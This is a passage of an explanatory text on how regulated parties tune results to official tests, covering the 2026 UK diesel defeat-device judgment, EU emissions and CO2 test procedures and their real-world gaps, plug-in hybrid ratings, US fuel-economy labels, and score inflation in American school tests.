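On 10 July 2026 Cockerill read the EU definition, which Great Britain had kept after Brexit, much more narrowly. The case was the first liability trial of claims by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The experts restored the original software and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road.

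The owners alleged roughly 40 defeat devices and said that about seven recognised the test cycle, though none was the same as Volkswagen's. The others were temperature windows, reductions at high speed or load, and details of how the catalysts were cleaned or supplied with urea. The owners argued that the controls should work on the road more or less as they did in the test, at any temperature from −15 to 40 °C, with only narrow exceptions. Cockerill observed that a device that briefly trimmed exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10 °C would then be illegal, and practically every diesel car of that generation would contain one.

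Some makers argued that the ban covers only true cheating. Others said that engineers need wide discretion to weigh NOx against carbon dioxide, other pollutants and safety. Cockerill thought that, at the extreme, this came close to letting makers do anything they liked as long as the car passed the test.

She accepted the makers' position on the central question. She held that a defeat device is one that "senses one or more parameters of the test (including its boundary)" and objectively has the purpose of making the controls work better in the test than outside it. Weaker controls on the road are not enough. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a summary of the judgment, notes that both sides agreed these cars did not have to meet the emission limits outside the approval test. That makes the narrow reading more plausible, since the broad one would in effect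 require some of the road performance that the limits did not. But the narrow reading gives the phrase about normal operation and use much less effect.

Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) explains that English courts remain bound by Court of Justice rulings from before Brexit took full effect but can depart from later ones. The 2020 ruling came two weeks before that date and is binding, but it concerned software that recognised the test, so it fits either reading fairly well. Cockerill was free to depart from the 2022 rulings, and she declined to follow one of them, *GSMB Invest*, because she thought it rested on a factual error by the Austrian court that had referred the case and that its legal reasoning was flawed.

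#### The two devices that failed

Only two of the alleged devices failed her test. The first, in one Mercedes, controlled the coolant temperature. It could keep the engine cooler for a time, which tends to reduce NOx. Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, describes the device as operating at the air and oil temperatures and the air pressure typical of the official test. A timer switched it off slightly after the test would have finished. Mercedes' expert had no credible explanation for this. The company had removed the device in a December 2015 update.

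The other was a combustion mode in some older Peugeot and Citroën cars, which split the main injection of fuel in two. The software used it only when seven main parameters were right, which happened in the most demanding part of the motorway phase of the test. In road tests across all the vehicles, it operated for one second. Cockerill accepted that its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still found that it worked in a way that gave the best results in the test. A court can therefore infer the forbidden purpose from a device's design, without a confession or an incriminating email, and a device can be unlawful even if there was an innocent reason for it.

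Because she expected an appeal, Cockerill also decided what would follow if her definition was too narrow. Even then, she would count as normal only air temperatures from 3 to 30 °C, altitudes up to about 600 metres and engine speeds and loads up to 95 per cent of the vehicle's range. The owners would also have to prove that each device actually weakened the controls. Constable lists the results for four makers but gives no count for Ford. The High Court's summary, however, mentions defeat devices in every lead maker's cars under this alternative.

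| Maker | Alleged devices | Prohibited on the court's reading | Prohibited on a broader reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Ford | No count given | 0 | At least 1 |

By the owners' count, changing the definition would raise the number of sample vehicles with a prohibited device from 3 to 12 of the 20. But most of the allegations would fail under either definition.

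Each column counts one Mercedes device, but they appear to be different devices. Cockerill was not persuaded that the coolant device reduced the effectiveness of the controls, according to Claims Journal. Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the company, reports in *Judgment handed down in Diesel Emissions litigation* (2026) that the allegation that succeeded on the broader reading concerned a function in two of the Mercedes cars. A device can count as a defeat device under a test of purpose even if it does little, and under a test of effect even if nobody designed it with the laboratory in mind.

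#### Reactions, appeal and compensation

Martyn Day, the owners' solicitor, told AFP that Britain was now the only significant place in Europe where carmakers were free to sell cars with such devices (Gulf News, *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*). Renault said it would try to recover its costs from the insurers and hedge funds that had backed the claims. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, said all its vehicles comply with the rules (Dawn, 2026).

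On 8 October 2026, the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). The owners' lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

Cockerill did give owners one important victory, the right to sue a maker for damages when a car has a prohibited device. In August Constable postponed the compensation trial for the other makers but kept the October date for Mercedes, which faces about 450,000 claimants according to Brick Court Chambers (2026). The trial is to decide how to value a car with a prohibited device and whether owners can also recover money for distress, for which they are seeking at least £500 each. Mercedes has told a London court that it owes buyers nothing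 because they lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

### Tests that makers could not rehearse

Regulators acted before the courts agreed. On 25 September 2015, a week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers in writing that it might test any vehicle under driving cycles and conditions that people could reasonably expect in normal use. It did not announce which cycles or conditions it would use. The agency already had this power, and the eCFR contains an equivalent rule for heavy-duty vehicles.

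A bad result on an unannounced test breaches no written limit, but it gives the EPA a reason to ask questions. Makers must disclose their auxiliary devices, so the agency can compare the result with what the maker declared. Without those declarations, a maker could offer a new technical explanation for every odd reading, as Volkswagen did for about a year.

Inspectors who look only for known types of defeat device could miss others. ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* lists three known types, which respond to the test cycle, to outside temperature or to a hot restart. It also lists other signals that software could use, including the steering wheel, the rear wheels and satellite positioning. Varying the test conditions broadly gives inspectors a chance of finding types that nobody has described yet.

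The EU chose a published road test with a numerical limit. From September 2017 new car models had to pass a test of real driving emissions, in which a portable analyser measures the exhaust on public roads. The trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and combines town, country and motorway driving in roughly equal parts. The speeds follow no prescribed sequence, so Volkswagen's method of matching distance against time would not work.

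The road test allows a tolerance, officially because portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory's. The laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, but the first cars subject to the road test could emit 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. The factor later fell to 1.43 and, for new models from September 2023, to 1.1, which allows 88 milligrams.

Germany's Federal Environment Agency estimated in 2019 that Euro 5 diesels emitted about 950 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, more than five times their laboratory limit, while the first diesels approved under the road test emitted about 50. The road test doesn't account for the whole drop. Makers were switching to better urea systems in the same years, the scandal had given them other reasons to cut emissions, and the newer cars were nearly new when measured. Still, a drop of this size is hard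 to explain without the change in the rules, because repeatedly tightening the laboratory limits had reduced emissions on the road much less.

The next standard, Euro 7, applies to new car models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. It leaves the NOx limits for cars unchanged but requires emission controls to last longer, in some cases for up to 200,000 kilometres or ten years. Cars must also have systems that monitor their emissions in everyday use, which will give authorities evidence from trips that testers did not choose. But the maker still supplies the sensors and software, so regulators will need a way to check those too.

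### What can still be tuned

The road test has published boundaries, and a maker can tune a car to them. A trip doesn't count if the temperature is below −7 °C, if the car goes above 1,300 metres or if the driver accelerates too hard. For the last condition, testers multiply speed by acceleration at each moment of the trip. In each part of the trip with an average speed *v* of up to 74.6 km/h, 95 per cent of the positive values must satisfy

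speed × acceleration ≤ 0.136*v* + 14.44

where the product is in watts per kilogram. If the average in town is 30 km/h, the bound is about 18.5, which corresponds to accelerating at 2.2 metres per second squared at that speed. The rule stops testers from failing a car by driving it absurdly, but it also tells the maker how hard a driver can accelerate before the result stops counting.

Software could use these boundaries to do what Volkswagen's did and leave the clean mode only once the trip could no longer be a valid test, for example after the car had climbed above 1,300 metres. That would clearly be a defeat device on the EU court's reading if drivers normally encounter such conditions. It would probably be one on Cockerill's reading too, because her definition includes the boundary of the test, but the owners would have to show that the software was designed that way because of the boundary.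 Such software could do much less damage than under the old laboratory cycle, because most ordinary driving falls within the boundaries.

Some tuning requires no device. Suppose a car emits 800 milligrams of NOx before its catalyst warms up and 20 milligrams per kilometre after that. The town part of the test must be at least 16 kilometres long, and over that distance the car averages 70 milligrams per kilometre and passes. On a four-kilometre trip it averages 220 milligrams per kilometre. The maker has done nothing illegal, but it has little reason to make the catalyst warm up faster.

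Exhaust filters raise a similar problem. Cockerill notes that burning a filter clean causes a spike in NOx and particles but usually doesn't happen during a laboratory test, so officials add a correction factor measured separately. The official result depends on how accurately that factor reflects the way people drive.

After agreeing the zone with truck-engine makers in 1998, American regulators learnt how much such boundaries can leave out. The road tests based on it excluded cold engines, high altitudes and any stretch in which the engine stayed in the zone for less than 30 seconds. When the EPA reviewed the data for a 2022 rule, it found that the tests counted well under a tenth of a typical truck's driving time and hardly any slow city traffic. The agency decided to replace the method with one that averages emissions over nearly all of a truck's operation, including idling.

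## Fuel economy and CO2: cars tuned to a laboratory cycle

Carmakers could improve their official CO2 figures without any defeat device. For about two decades the European fuel-consumption test let them choose the tyres, the temperature and the state of the battery, and they learnt to choose whatever lowered the result. Most of this was legal. By 2016 new cars emitted over a third more CO2 on the road than in the official test.

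Burning a litre of petrol always produces about 2.3 kilograms of CO2, so a car's CO2 figure also measures its fuel consumption. Until 2017, both figures for new European models came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a roller test that covered 11 km in just under 20 minutes. The car averaged about 34 km/h and stood still for almost a quarter of the time.

Little depended on the test result until 2007, when the European Union announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each maker's new cars, according to *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019). The EU passed the limit into law in 2009 and enforced it from 2012, without changing the test. No maker met the limit when the EU announced it, and makers that left their cars unchanged would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per car. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands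 also tied car taxes to the official figure.

### What the NEDC left open

The European Environment Agency's *Flexibilities in the NEDC test* sorts carmakers' options into those in the roller test and those in the coast-down test that comes before it. A car on rollers meets no air resistance, so the laboratory sets the rollers to imitate it. To find the right setting, called the road load, the carmaker drives the car up to speed on a track, puts it in neutral and times how long it takes to slow down. If the car rolls for longer, the laboratory sets a lower resistance, and the engine burns less fuel in every later test.

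A maker could prepare the car for this run. TNO (2012), a Dutch research institute, lists optimised wheel alignment and tyres with low rolling resistance among the options. Reynaert and Sallee, citing media and industry accounts, add that makers taped over body seams, removed side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. In separate slides, TNO (2012) reported road loads in realistic conditions 24 to 66 per cent above the official ones.

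Outsiders found this hard to check. ICCT (2016) collected independent road loads for 29 models but could compare only 19 with the official values, which the French and German authorities supplied. Authorities in Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom refused to release theirs, citing confidentiality. Makers also rarely repeat a coast-down while a model is in production, so a single unusually good result could lower the official figure for years.

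The roller test gave carmakers further choices. The NEDC sorted cars into weight classes and ignored optional equipment, so a maker could test the barest version and cut its weight to just under a class boundary. The laboratory could be between 20 and 30 °C, and a car that had stood overnight at the warm end started with thinner oil. Cars with manual gearboxes had to change gear at fixed speeds, so makers could lower fuel use by fitting long gear ratios that kept the engine turning slowly at those speeds. The maker could also declare a CO2 value up to 4 per cent below the one measured.

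Starting the test with a full battery could lower a car's measured fuel consumption and CO2 emissions. Suppose the car's electrical systems draw 200 watts. A full battery can supply them for the whole test, so the alternator hardly has to run. On the road, the engine has to generate that power. At the NEDC's average speed and with ordinary efficiencies, this uses a little over 0.2 litres of fuel per 100 km in a petrol car, which adds about 5 grams of CO2 per kilometre.

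| Choice | How it lowers the official figure | Rough worth for a car at 130 g/km |
|---|---|---|
| Road load and test weight | Best tyres, smoothest track, no optional equipment | 15 to 20 g/km |
| Battery | Full at the start, so the alternator hardly runs | About 5 g/km |
| Declared value | Up to 4 per cent below the measurement | Up to 5 g/km |
| Temperature | Car stands overnight near 30 °C | Perhaps 2 g/km |
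| Gear ratios and smooth driving | Engine turns slowly; driver stays at the easy edge of the speed tolerance | Small for most cars |

The first estimate comes from carmakers, who calculated how much the heavier test weight and higher road load of the next procedure would add for a group of cars. Part of that difference comes from a stricter definition of the car, so the estimate is an upper bound on what clever preparation achieved. Few carmakers can have used every option fully on every model. In *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions*, a study for the European Commission, Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues (2016) attribute about a quarter of the total gap between test and road to optimised testing. With a gap of 40 per cent, that is around 10 percentage points, or 13 g/km on the same car.

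Another quarter of the gap, by their estimate, came from technology that saves more on the NEDC than on the road. The clearest case is stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car stands still. An engine that burns 0.7 litres an hour at idle uses about 0.05 litres during the stops in the NEDC, or roughly 11 g/km of CO2 over the 11 km cycle. A commuter who averages 50 km/h and stands still for a tenth of the time would save only about 3 g/km with the same device. The device does improve the car, but the official figure shows nearly four times the saving that this driver gets.

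### How the gap grew

The real-world gap is the percentage by which a car's CO2 emissions on the road exceed its official figure. The ICCT tracked it in a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road*, mostly using fuel records that drivers keep for themselves. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) updates those findings with records from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where people log their fuel and mileage. The average gap was 4 per cent for cars first registered in 2001 and about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016.

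Drivers who log every tank may not be typical, so Reynaert and Sallee used a Dutch fuel card instead. Most of its users drove company cars and had employers who paid for the fuel. At each fill the system recorded the litres, and the driver typed in the odometer reading. After removing unreliable entries, the two economists had 24 million fills by 266,000 drivers between January 2004 and May 2015. For each fill they calculated

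gap = (*r* − *l*) / *l*

where *r* is the litres used per 100 km since the previous fill and *l* is the car's official consumption. A car rated at 4.5 litres that uses 5.4 has a gap of 20 per cent.

Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for models released in 2006 to less than 4 litres for those released in 2014. On the road, consumption fell only from 6.5 litres for the 2008 models to 5.9 litres for the 2014 ones. The gap between the official and on-road figures grew from around 12 per cent for the oldest cars in the data to almost 55 per cent for the newest, and most of the increase came after the EU announced its limit. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65 per cent of the official improvement since that announcement was false.

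The researchers compared successive versions of the same model, because the average gap would have risen without any gaming if Dutch drivers had switched to models that always had large gaps. They also controlled for how far each person drove and for the month and year of each fill, which covers weather, congestion and fuel prices. The gap still widened by 41 percentage points from the oldest cars to the newest. When they also controlled for the car's age, it widened by 34 points, the lowest of their main estimates.

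All ten brands in Reynaert and Sallee's comparison had much larger gaps after 2010 than before 2007, and the spread between models hardly changed. This pattern fits a limit on fleet averages, because a gram saved on any model counts towards the limit and a trick that works on one test car usually works on others. But it leaves no group of honest makers for comparison, and the EU had announced its limit years ahead, so there was no sudden start date. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive, though they could think of no plausible alternative explanation. They also cite a study of Japan, where fuel-economy standards rise in steps, which made it possible to compare cars on either side of a step. That study also found gaming.

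### Weather, speed and the makers' reply

Carmakers mostly replied that they had followed the rules. Their European association, ACEA, described the NEDC as outdated and supported a new test. It also argued that no laboratory cycle can match every driver's fuel consumption, because consumption depends on the route, weather, load and driver.

That reply explains much of the gap. Ligterink and colleagues assign half of it to real conditions, speeds and loads, and to equipment such as air conditioning that the NEDC left switched off, none of which has to do with how makers tested. Driving at steady high speed matters most. Cold weather also widens the gap, because cold air is denser and causes more drag. Driving style seems to matter less than people think, at least on busy Dutch roads. When TNO told its test drivers to drive economically or sportily on the same route, their consumption differed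 only a little.

The reply doesn't explain why the gap grew. European winters were no colder in 2014 than in 2004, and the NEDC was equally unrealistic in both years. Factors that affect old and new cars equally cancel out when the two are compared, so a growing gap is much better evidence of gaming than a large one.

A small gap doesn't prove that a test is good, either. Ligterink and colleagues think the early test results were close to real-world fuel use by accident. The NEDC exaggerated the fuel that cars use when idling and warming up and left out much of what they use at high speed, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. As carmakers reduced idling and warm-up losses, the first error shrank and no longer offset the second. Some of the growth in the gap therefore came from engineers improving the parts of driving that the test weighted too heavily. Like the schools discussed earlier,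 carmakers were shifting effort toward what was tested, and they would have had a reason to do so even if the tests had been run scrupulously.

Percentages can also mislead, because the same extra emissions are a larger percentage of a lower rating. If air conditioning adds 20 g/km to every car, the gap is 12.5 per cent for a car rated at 160 g/km and almost 17 per cent for one rated at 120. Reynaert and Sallee therefore repeated their analysis in litres and found the same upward trend. They also considered whether the gap grew because people drive more carelessly once their cars use less fuel. If so, it should have grown faster among diesels, which are cheaper to run, but it did not.

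The makers are right that a gap is normal, but that doesn't explain how much it has grown. Reynaert and Sallee go a bit too far in calling all of the growth gaming, because that puts a stop-start system in the same category as a taped-up door.

### An official reduction in grams

A car's real emissions equal its official figure multiplied by one plus the gap, so a growing gap counteracts a fall in the official figure. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024), an earlier report in the same ICCT series, gives averages for German combustion and hybrid cars that show the size of this effect.

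In 2009 the cars had an official average of 146 g/km and emitted 172 on the road, a gap of 18 per cent. In 2022 the official average was 118, converted to the old NEDC scale, and the cars emitted 162, a gap of 37 per cent. Official emissions had therefore fallen by 28 g/km, but road emissions had fallen by only 10. The remaining 18 g/km, or 64 per cent of the official reduction, did not occur on the road. This share is very close to Reynaert and Sallee's estimate, although it comes from different drivers, a different country and a longer period. If the gap had reached 46 per cent, the cars of 2022 would have emitted as much on the road as those of 2009.

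### Who gained and who lost

Reynaert and Sallee argue that car buyers as a group probably came out ahead, at least financially, even though they paid for fuel savings they never got. Governments that taxed cars by their official CO2 lost revenue.

Their reasoning starts from the cost of honest compliance. A maker would have to add expensive technology, or raise the prices of cars that use more fuel and lower those of economical ones until enough people switch, and buyers bear the cost either way. Gaming the test saves the maker some of that cost, and competition passes part of the saving on to buyers. But buyers who believe the official figure choose the wrong car, or buy one when they otherwise wouldn't have.

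Reynaert and Sallee estimated both effects with a model of the Dutch car market in 2007. In one scenario, a rule requires makers to cut average consumption by 5 per cent, and they achieve the whole cut by gaming. Even if no buyer recognises the gaming, households gain €215 on average compared with honest compliance. They gain €232 from lower prices and lose €17 from bad choices. Without any rule, the same gaming costs households €24, because makers use the flattering figures only to charge more. The published article (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) also concludes that buyers gain on balance.

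The result depends on the assumption that buyers already value fuel savings correctly. If they undervalue them and the technology is as cheap as engineers estimate, honest compliance would have benefited buyers, and gaming costs them €375 per household. None of these sums includes climate damage. In the main simulation, gaming leaves emissions per car about 6 per cent higher than honest compliance would, and it also increases sales.

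Honest makers also lose profit when others game the test. In the model, with the rule in force, a maker that games alone increases its profit by 38 per cent, and one that stays honest while all the others game loses 16 per cent. Without the rule, the gain is 20 per cent and the loss is 10 per cent. A strict limit with a weak test thus increases the profit a maker forgoes by staying honest, which helps explain why every brand's gap grew.

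### The WLTP and its starting values

*The WLTP* (Mock, Kühlwein and colleagues, 2014) described the NEDC as full of tolerances and no longer suited to modern technology. From September 2017 new models had to be tested under its replacement, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), and a year later so did nearly all new cars. The new cycle lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h, with much less time spent stationary. The new speeds alone made little difference to the result, because several effects cancelled out, and the stricter test settings mattered more. Laboratories now have to count the weight of optional equipment, use more realistic tyres and road loads, calculate gear changes separately for each car, correct for the state of the battery and adjust the result to 14 °C, which is closer to European weather.

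The EU also tried to prevent gains from the remaining test tolerances. European Commission (2018) accepted that a test needs some margin but introduced a method to correct results to what the car would have achieved at the exact prescribed settings. Driving at whichever edge of the speed tolerance uses less fuel should then no longer improve the result.

Changing the test gave makers a new incentive to overstate CO2 emissions instead of understating them. The Commission had proposed targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from each maker's WLTP level around 2021, so a higher starting value would make the target easier to meet. If a maker inflates its starting value from 115 to 120 g/km, a target 15 per cent below it rises from about 98 to 102 g/km. In July 2018 the Commission told member states that it had found signs of such inflation. Makers were declaring WLTP values that were on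 average 4.5 per cent higher than the measured ones, and in some cases 13 per cent higher. Some had apparently started the test with an empty battery or with the stop-start system switched off, the reverse of what they had done under the NEDC.

During the changeover, makers still had to meet the old NEDC targets, so officials used a computer model to convert WLTP results into NEDC values. Makers therefore wanted a low NEDC value for each car, but also a high WLTP value, because later targets would be based on WLTP results. The European Commission (2017) had already warned, in rules for vans, against using the model and the tolerances to lower the values that counted towards targets. In 2019, the EU based its targets for 2025 and 2030 on measured WLTP values instead of declared ones, which removed most of the benefit of inflating the declared values.

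The WLTP brought official figures closer to those from real-world driving. For German cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues find an average gap of 30 per cent against the NEDC values and only about 8 per cent against the WLTP values. Some of this improvement may not be real, because makers had a reason to declare high values, which make the gap look smaller. The gap would then grow once that reason was gone.

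The gap grew, from 7.7 per cent in 2018 to 14.1 per cent in 2022 by Dornoff and colleagues' estimate. Díaz and colleagues, using newer data from the same website, report 11 to 12 per cent for 2021 to 2023 and no further growth in 2024. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the factor used to convert fuel consumption to CO2. In their 2024 report, Dornoff and colleagues assumed that a petrol car using one litre per 100 km emits 23.4 g/km, while Díaz and colleagues assumed 22.78 in 2026. The lower factor alone reduces the gap by about three percentage points. Such choices affect the size of the gap in every year but have much less effect on its growth.

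### Fuel meters in eight million cars

Since 2021 nearly all new cars in the EU with a combustion engine have had to carry a meter that records their total fuel use and distance. Garages read it during repairs, and inspectors have read it at periodic inspections since 2023, if the owner agrees. Some cars send the data to the maker wirelessly. Makers and member states pass the readings to the Commission. A maker cannot tune a car to this measurement as it could to the NEDC, because the totals include every trip.

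Díaz and colleagues analysed about 7.8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. The average car, excluding plug-in hybrids, emitted 18 per cent more CO2 than its official value if registered in 2021 and 19 per cent more if registered in 2023. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, which unlike Díaz and colleagues does not weight the sample to match new registrations, puts the gap at about 18.5 per cent for 2021, 19 per cent for 2022 and almost 23 per cent for 2023. The jump in 2023 is doubtful because the data cover only 13 per cent of the cars registered that year, and expensive models that transmit their data wirelessly may be overrepresented.

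The meters show gaps 5 to 7 percentage points larger than the Spritmonitor records do. The most likely reason is that Spritmonitor includes few company cars, which make up around 60 per cent of new registrations in Europe. Earlier ICCT research found that the gaps for company cars are about 8 points larger than those for private cars.

The average gap differed a lot between brands: it was 9 per cent for Toyota and 26 per cent for both Renault and Fiat. In the Dutch data from before 2015, however, Toyota was among the three brands with the largest gaps. A brand's position evidently depends on how well its technology suits the test in use at the time and on who buys its cars, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that a manufacturer cheated.

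The Commission must publish a method by 2026 for using the meter data to adjust each maker's official performance from 2030, so that the gap cannot keep growing. Díaz and colleagues want the adjustment to start in 2027. A maker whose gap widened would get a stricter target, which would cancel the benefit of tuning cars to the test without anyone having to prove the tuning.

### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed electric share

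Plug-in hybrids have a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and a combustion engine for when it runs down. Their official CO2 depends on an assumption about the owner. The laboratory measures emissions while the car is using up its battery charge and again once the battery is empty, and combines the two:

official CO2 = *U* × (emissions while using the charge) + (1 − *U*) × (emissions with the battery empty)

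The utility factor *U* is the share of driving that the owner is assumed to do on battery charge. It comes from a curve in the regulation and rises with the car's electric range. Under the original WLTP curve, a range of 60 km gave a utility factor of about 80 per cent.

A car that emits nothing while using its charge and 150 g/km afterwards has an official figure of 30 g/km if its utility factor is 80 per cent. If the owner drives only 30 per cent of the distance on electricity, the car emits 105 g/km, 250 per cent more than the official figure. The laboratory measured both modes correctly, so the whole error comes from the utility factor, *U*.

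Real gaps are at least that large. According to Díaz and colleagues, plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more than their official values, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401 per cent more, or five times the official figure. A 2024 Commission report lists the average 2021 plug-in at about 40 g/km officially and about 140 g/km on the road. Diesel plug-ins, almost all made by Mercedes, had a gap of 736 per cent in 2023.

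Díaz and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the assumed share of electric driving. Many plug-in hybrids are company cars, and a driver whose employer pays for petrol but not for electricity at home has little reason to charge the car. Growth in the gap is harder to interpret for plug-in hybrids than for other cars, because a bigger battery raises the assumed electric share and lowers the official figure even if the owner never charges it. The percentage gap can therefore rise sharply without any rise in real emissions. If the car in the example had an official figure of 20 g/km and still emitted 105 g/km, its gap would be 425 per cent.

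Makers could benefit from this without manipulating anything, since regulators had written the generous assumption into the rules. They could get a very low official figure by fitting a large battery, and they had no stake in whether customers charged it. The EU lowered the curve for new models from 2025, which reduced the utility factor for a 60 km range to about half. A further cut planned for 2027 would reduce it to about 30 per cent. Carmakers' associations have opposed the second cut, arguing that people will charge more often as public charging improves.

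Plug-ins also weaken the EU's overall results. Among cars with exhaust emissions, official average CO2 fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 1 per cent. Their estimate of the decline is probably too low because they used Spritmonitor data for the earlier years and data from the meters, which show larger gaps, from 2021. Even a correction of several points would leave the real decline far below the official one.

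### American labels and false road loads

The United States keeps two sets of fuel-economy figures. Regulators use the results of old city and highway tests, almost unchanged, to decide whether a carmaker meets the national standard. The EPA lowers those results for the label on the car's window. From 1985 it cut the city figure by 10 per cent and the highway figure by 22 per cent. Since model year 2008 the label has also accounted for fast driving, air conditioning and cold weather, and its figure is often a fifth or more below the one used for the standard.

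An American buyer thus gets a fairly realistic number, even though the standard still uses an optimistic one. But a fixed deduction corrects only for the usual size of the gap, so if a maker finds a new way to improve its laboratory result, the label improves too. The United States has other safeguards against that. Its rules describe the test car in more detail than the NEDC did, according to Reynaert and Sallee, and the ICCT notes that coast-down results are public in the United States but confidential in the EU. The EPA also retests some models itself.

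After drivers complained that they could not match the mileage on the label, the EPA retested Hyundai and Kia cars and found in 2012 that the companies had reported road loads that were too low. The companies reduced the ratings of about 900,000 cars, mostly by one or two miles per gallon, but by six for one version of the Kia Soul. The government alleged that they had picked favourable results from a large number of coast-down runs instead of averaging them. The companies blamed errors in their procedure. In 2014 they agreed to pay a civil penalty of $100 million and gave up emission credits worth more than $200 million.

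In April 2016 Mitsubishi admitted that it had submitted false road loads for about 625,000 minicars in Japan, most of which Nissan sold under its own name. Nissan had noticed the problem when its own measurements didn't match Mitsubishi's. For some versions Mitsubishi had calculated the road load without driving the car, and since 1991 it had used a different coast-down method from the one Japanese law required. Official testers ran the roller tests properly, but set the rollers to the figures Mitsubishi gave them. The transport ministry later decided to send inspectors to some coast-down runs without notice.

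## School tests: scores that rise faster than learning

A driver can check a car's official fuel consumption at the petrol pump, but what pupils know shows up only in other tests or years later. Researchers who suspect score inflation therefore look for an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody had reason to prepare for. If scores rise much faster on the official test than on the audit test, some of the rise is probably specific to the official test. American researchers have found this difference many times, but they disagree about what causes it.

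### What depends on the scores

By the 1990s many American states rewarded or penalised schools for their results. Kentucky promised teachers money for better scores, as Education Week reported in 1998. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, a paper by Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) from the research organisation RAND, describes higher stakes in Texas. Pupils there had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results counted in evaluating teachers and principals and sometimes in setting their pay.

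The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended this to the whole country. Each state had to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8, and schools that kept missing their targets could eventually lose their staff. The law that replaced it in 2015 kept the tests but let states decide most of the penalties.

Koretz distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Three of them, teaching more, working harder and finding better methods, should produce real learning. The other four are coaching, cheating, alignment with the curriculum and reallocation, his term for shifting effort toward tested material. An audit test can miss an important form of reallocation, which is moving time between subjects. If a school takes an hour a week from science and gives it to mathematics, its pupils will do better on any mathematics test, but nobody will notice what they have lost in science unless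 somebody tests that too.

Targets can also influence which pupils get attention. If only the number of passes counts, a teacher gains nothing by helping a child who will fail anyway or one who is sure to pass. Economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that after such rules took effect in Chicago, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest.

### A district that took its old test again

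In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district, which they promised not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until spring 1986, then switched in 1987 to another with a similar format. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

They reported most results in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil seven months into third grade, which is when the district held its tests. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986. The next year it scored 3.7 on the new one, partly because pupils and teachers didn't know the test and partly because the publisher had set its norms more recently, against stronger pupils. By 1990 the median school's score had risen to 4.3.

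On the old test, which teachers no longer prepared pupils for, the median school now scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. The official results covered only the current test, on which pupils had improved, so the schools appeared to have recovered.

The researchers made several other comparisons in 1990. The table shows median mathematics scores. Scores on the old test have been converted to norms from about the same date as the current test's norms.

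| Compared with the current test | Current test | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, by school | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Old test, same pupils | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Parallel form of the current test, same pupils | 4.9 | 4.8 |

On the old test, the typical pupil in the second row fell from the 67th national percentile to the 51st. Other pupils took a test that the researchers wrote to cover the same content as the current one, but with open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. Such questions are harder, so the researchers first used two other districts to work out equivalent scores on the two tests. Even after this adjustment, the pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics than on the current test.

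A parallel form has different questions of the same type, and the researchers included one because pupils might not try on a test that didn't count. If lack of effort explained the low scores on the old test, it should also have lowered scores on the parallel form. Cheating should also have left scores lower on the parallel form than on the official test, because a teacher who had leaked the official questions or corrected the answer sheets could not have helped pupils with new questions. Scores on the official test and the parallel form were almost the same. This isn't conclusive, because the comparison involved only 136 pupils in mathematics and practice on the official test may have hidden a small loss of effort. But it suggests that teachers in this district were preparing pupils for a type of question rather than for particular questions they had seen.

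Changes in the pupil population don't explain the decline either, because the share of minority pupils in the average school hardly changed. The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old reading test had also fallen by four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. Reading scores on the current test had barely risen since 1987, so there was little new score inflation to find.

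### Kentucky and Texas against the national assessment

Most later studies used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what pupils know. Trained administrators, rather than class teachers, give it in a sample of schools, and no pupil or school gets a result. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the survey can cover far more of a subject than a single exam.

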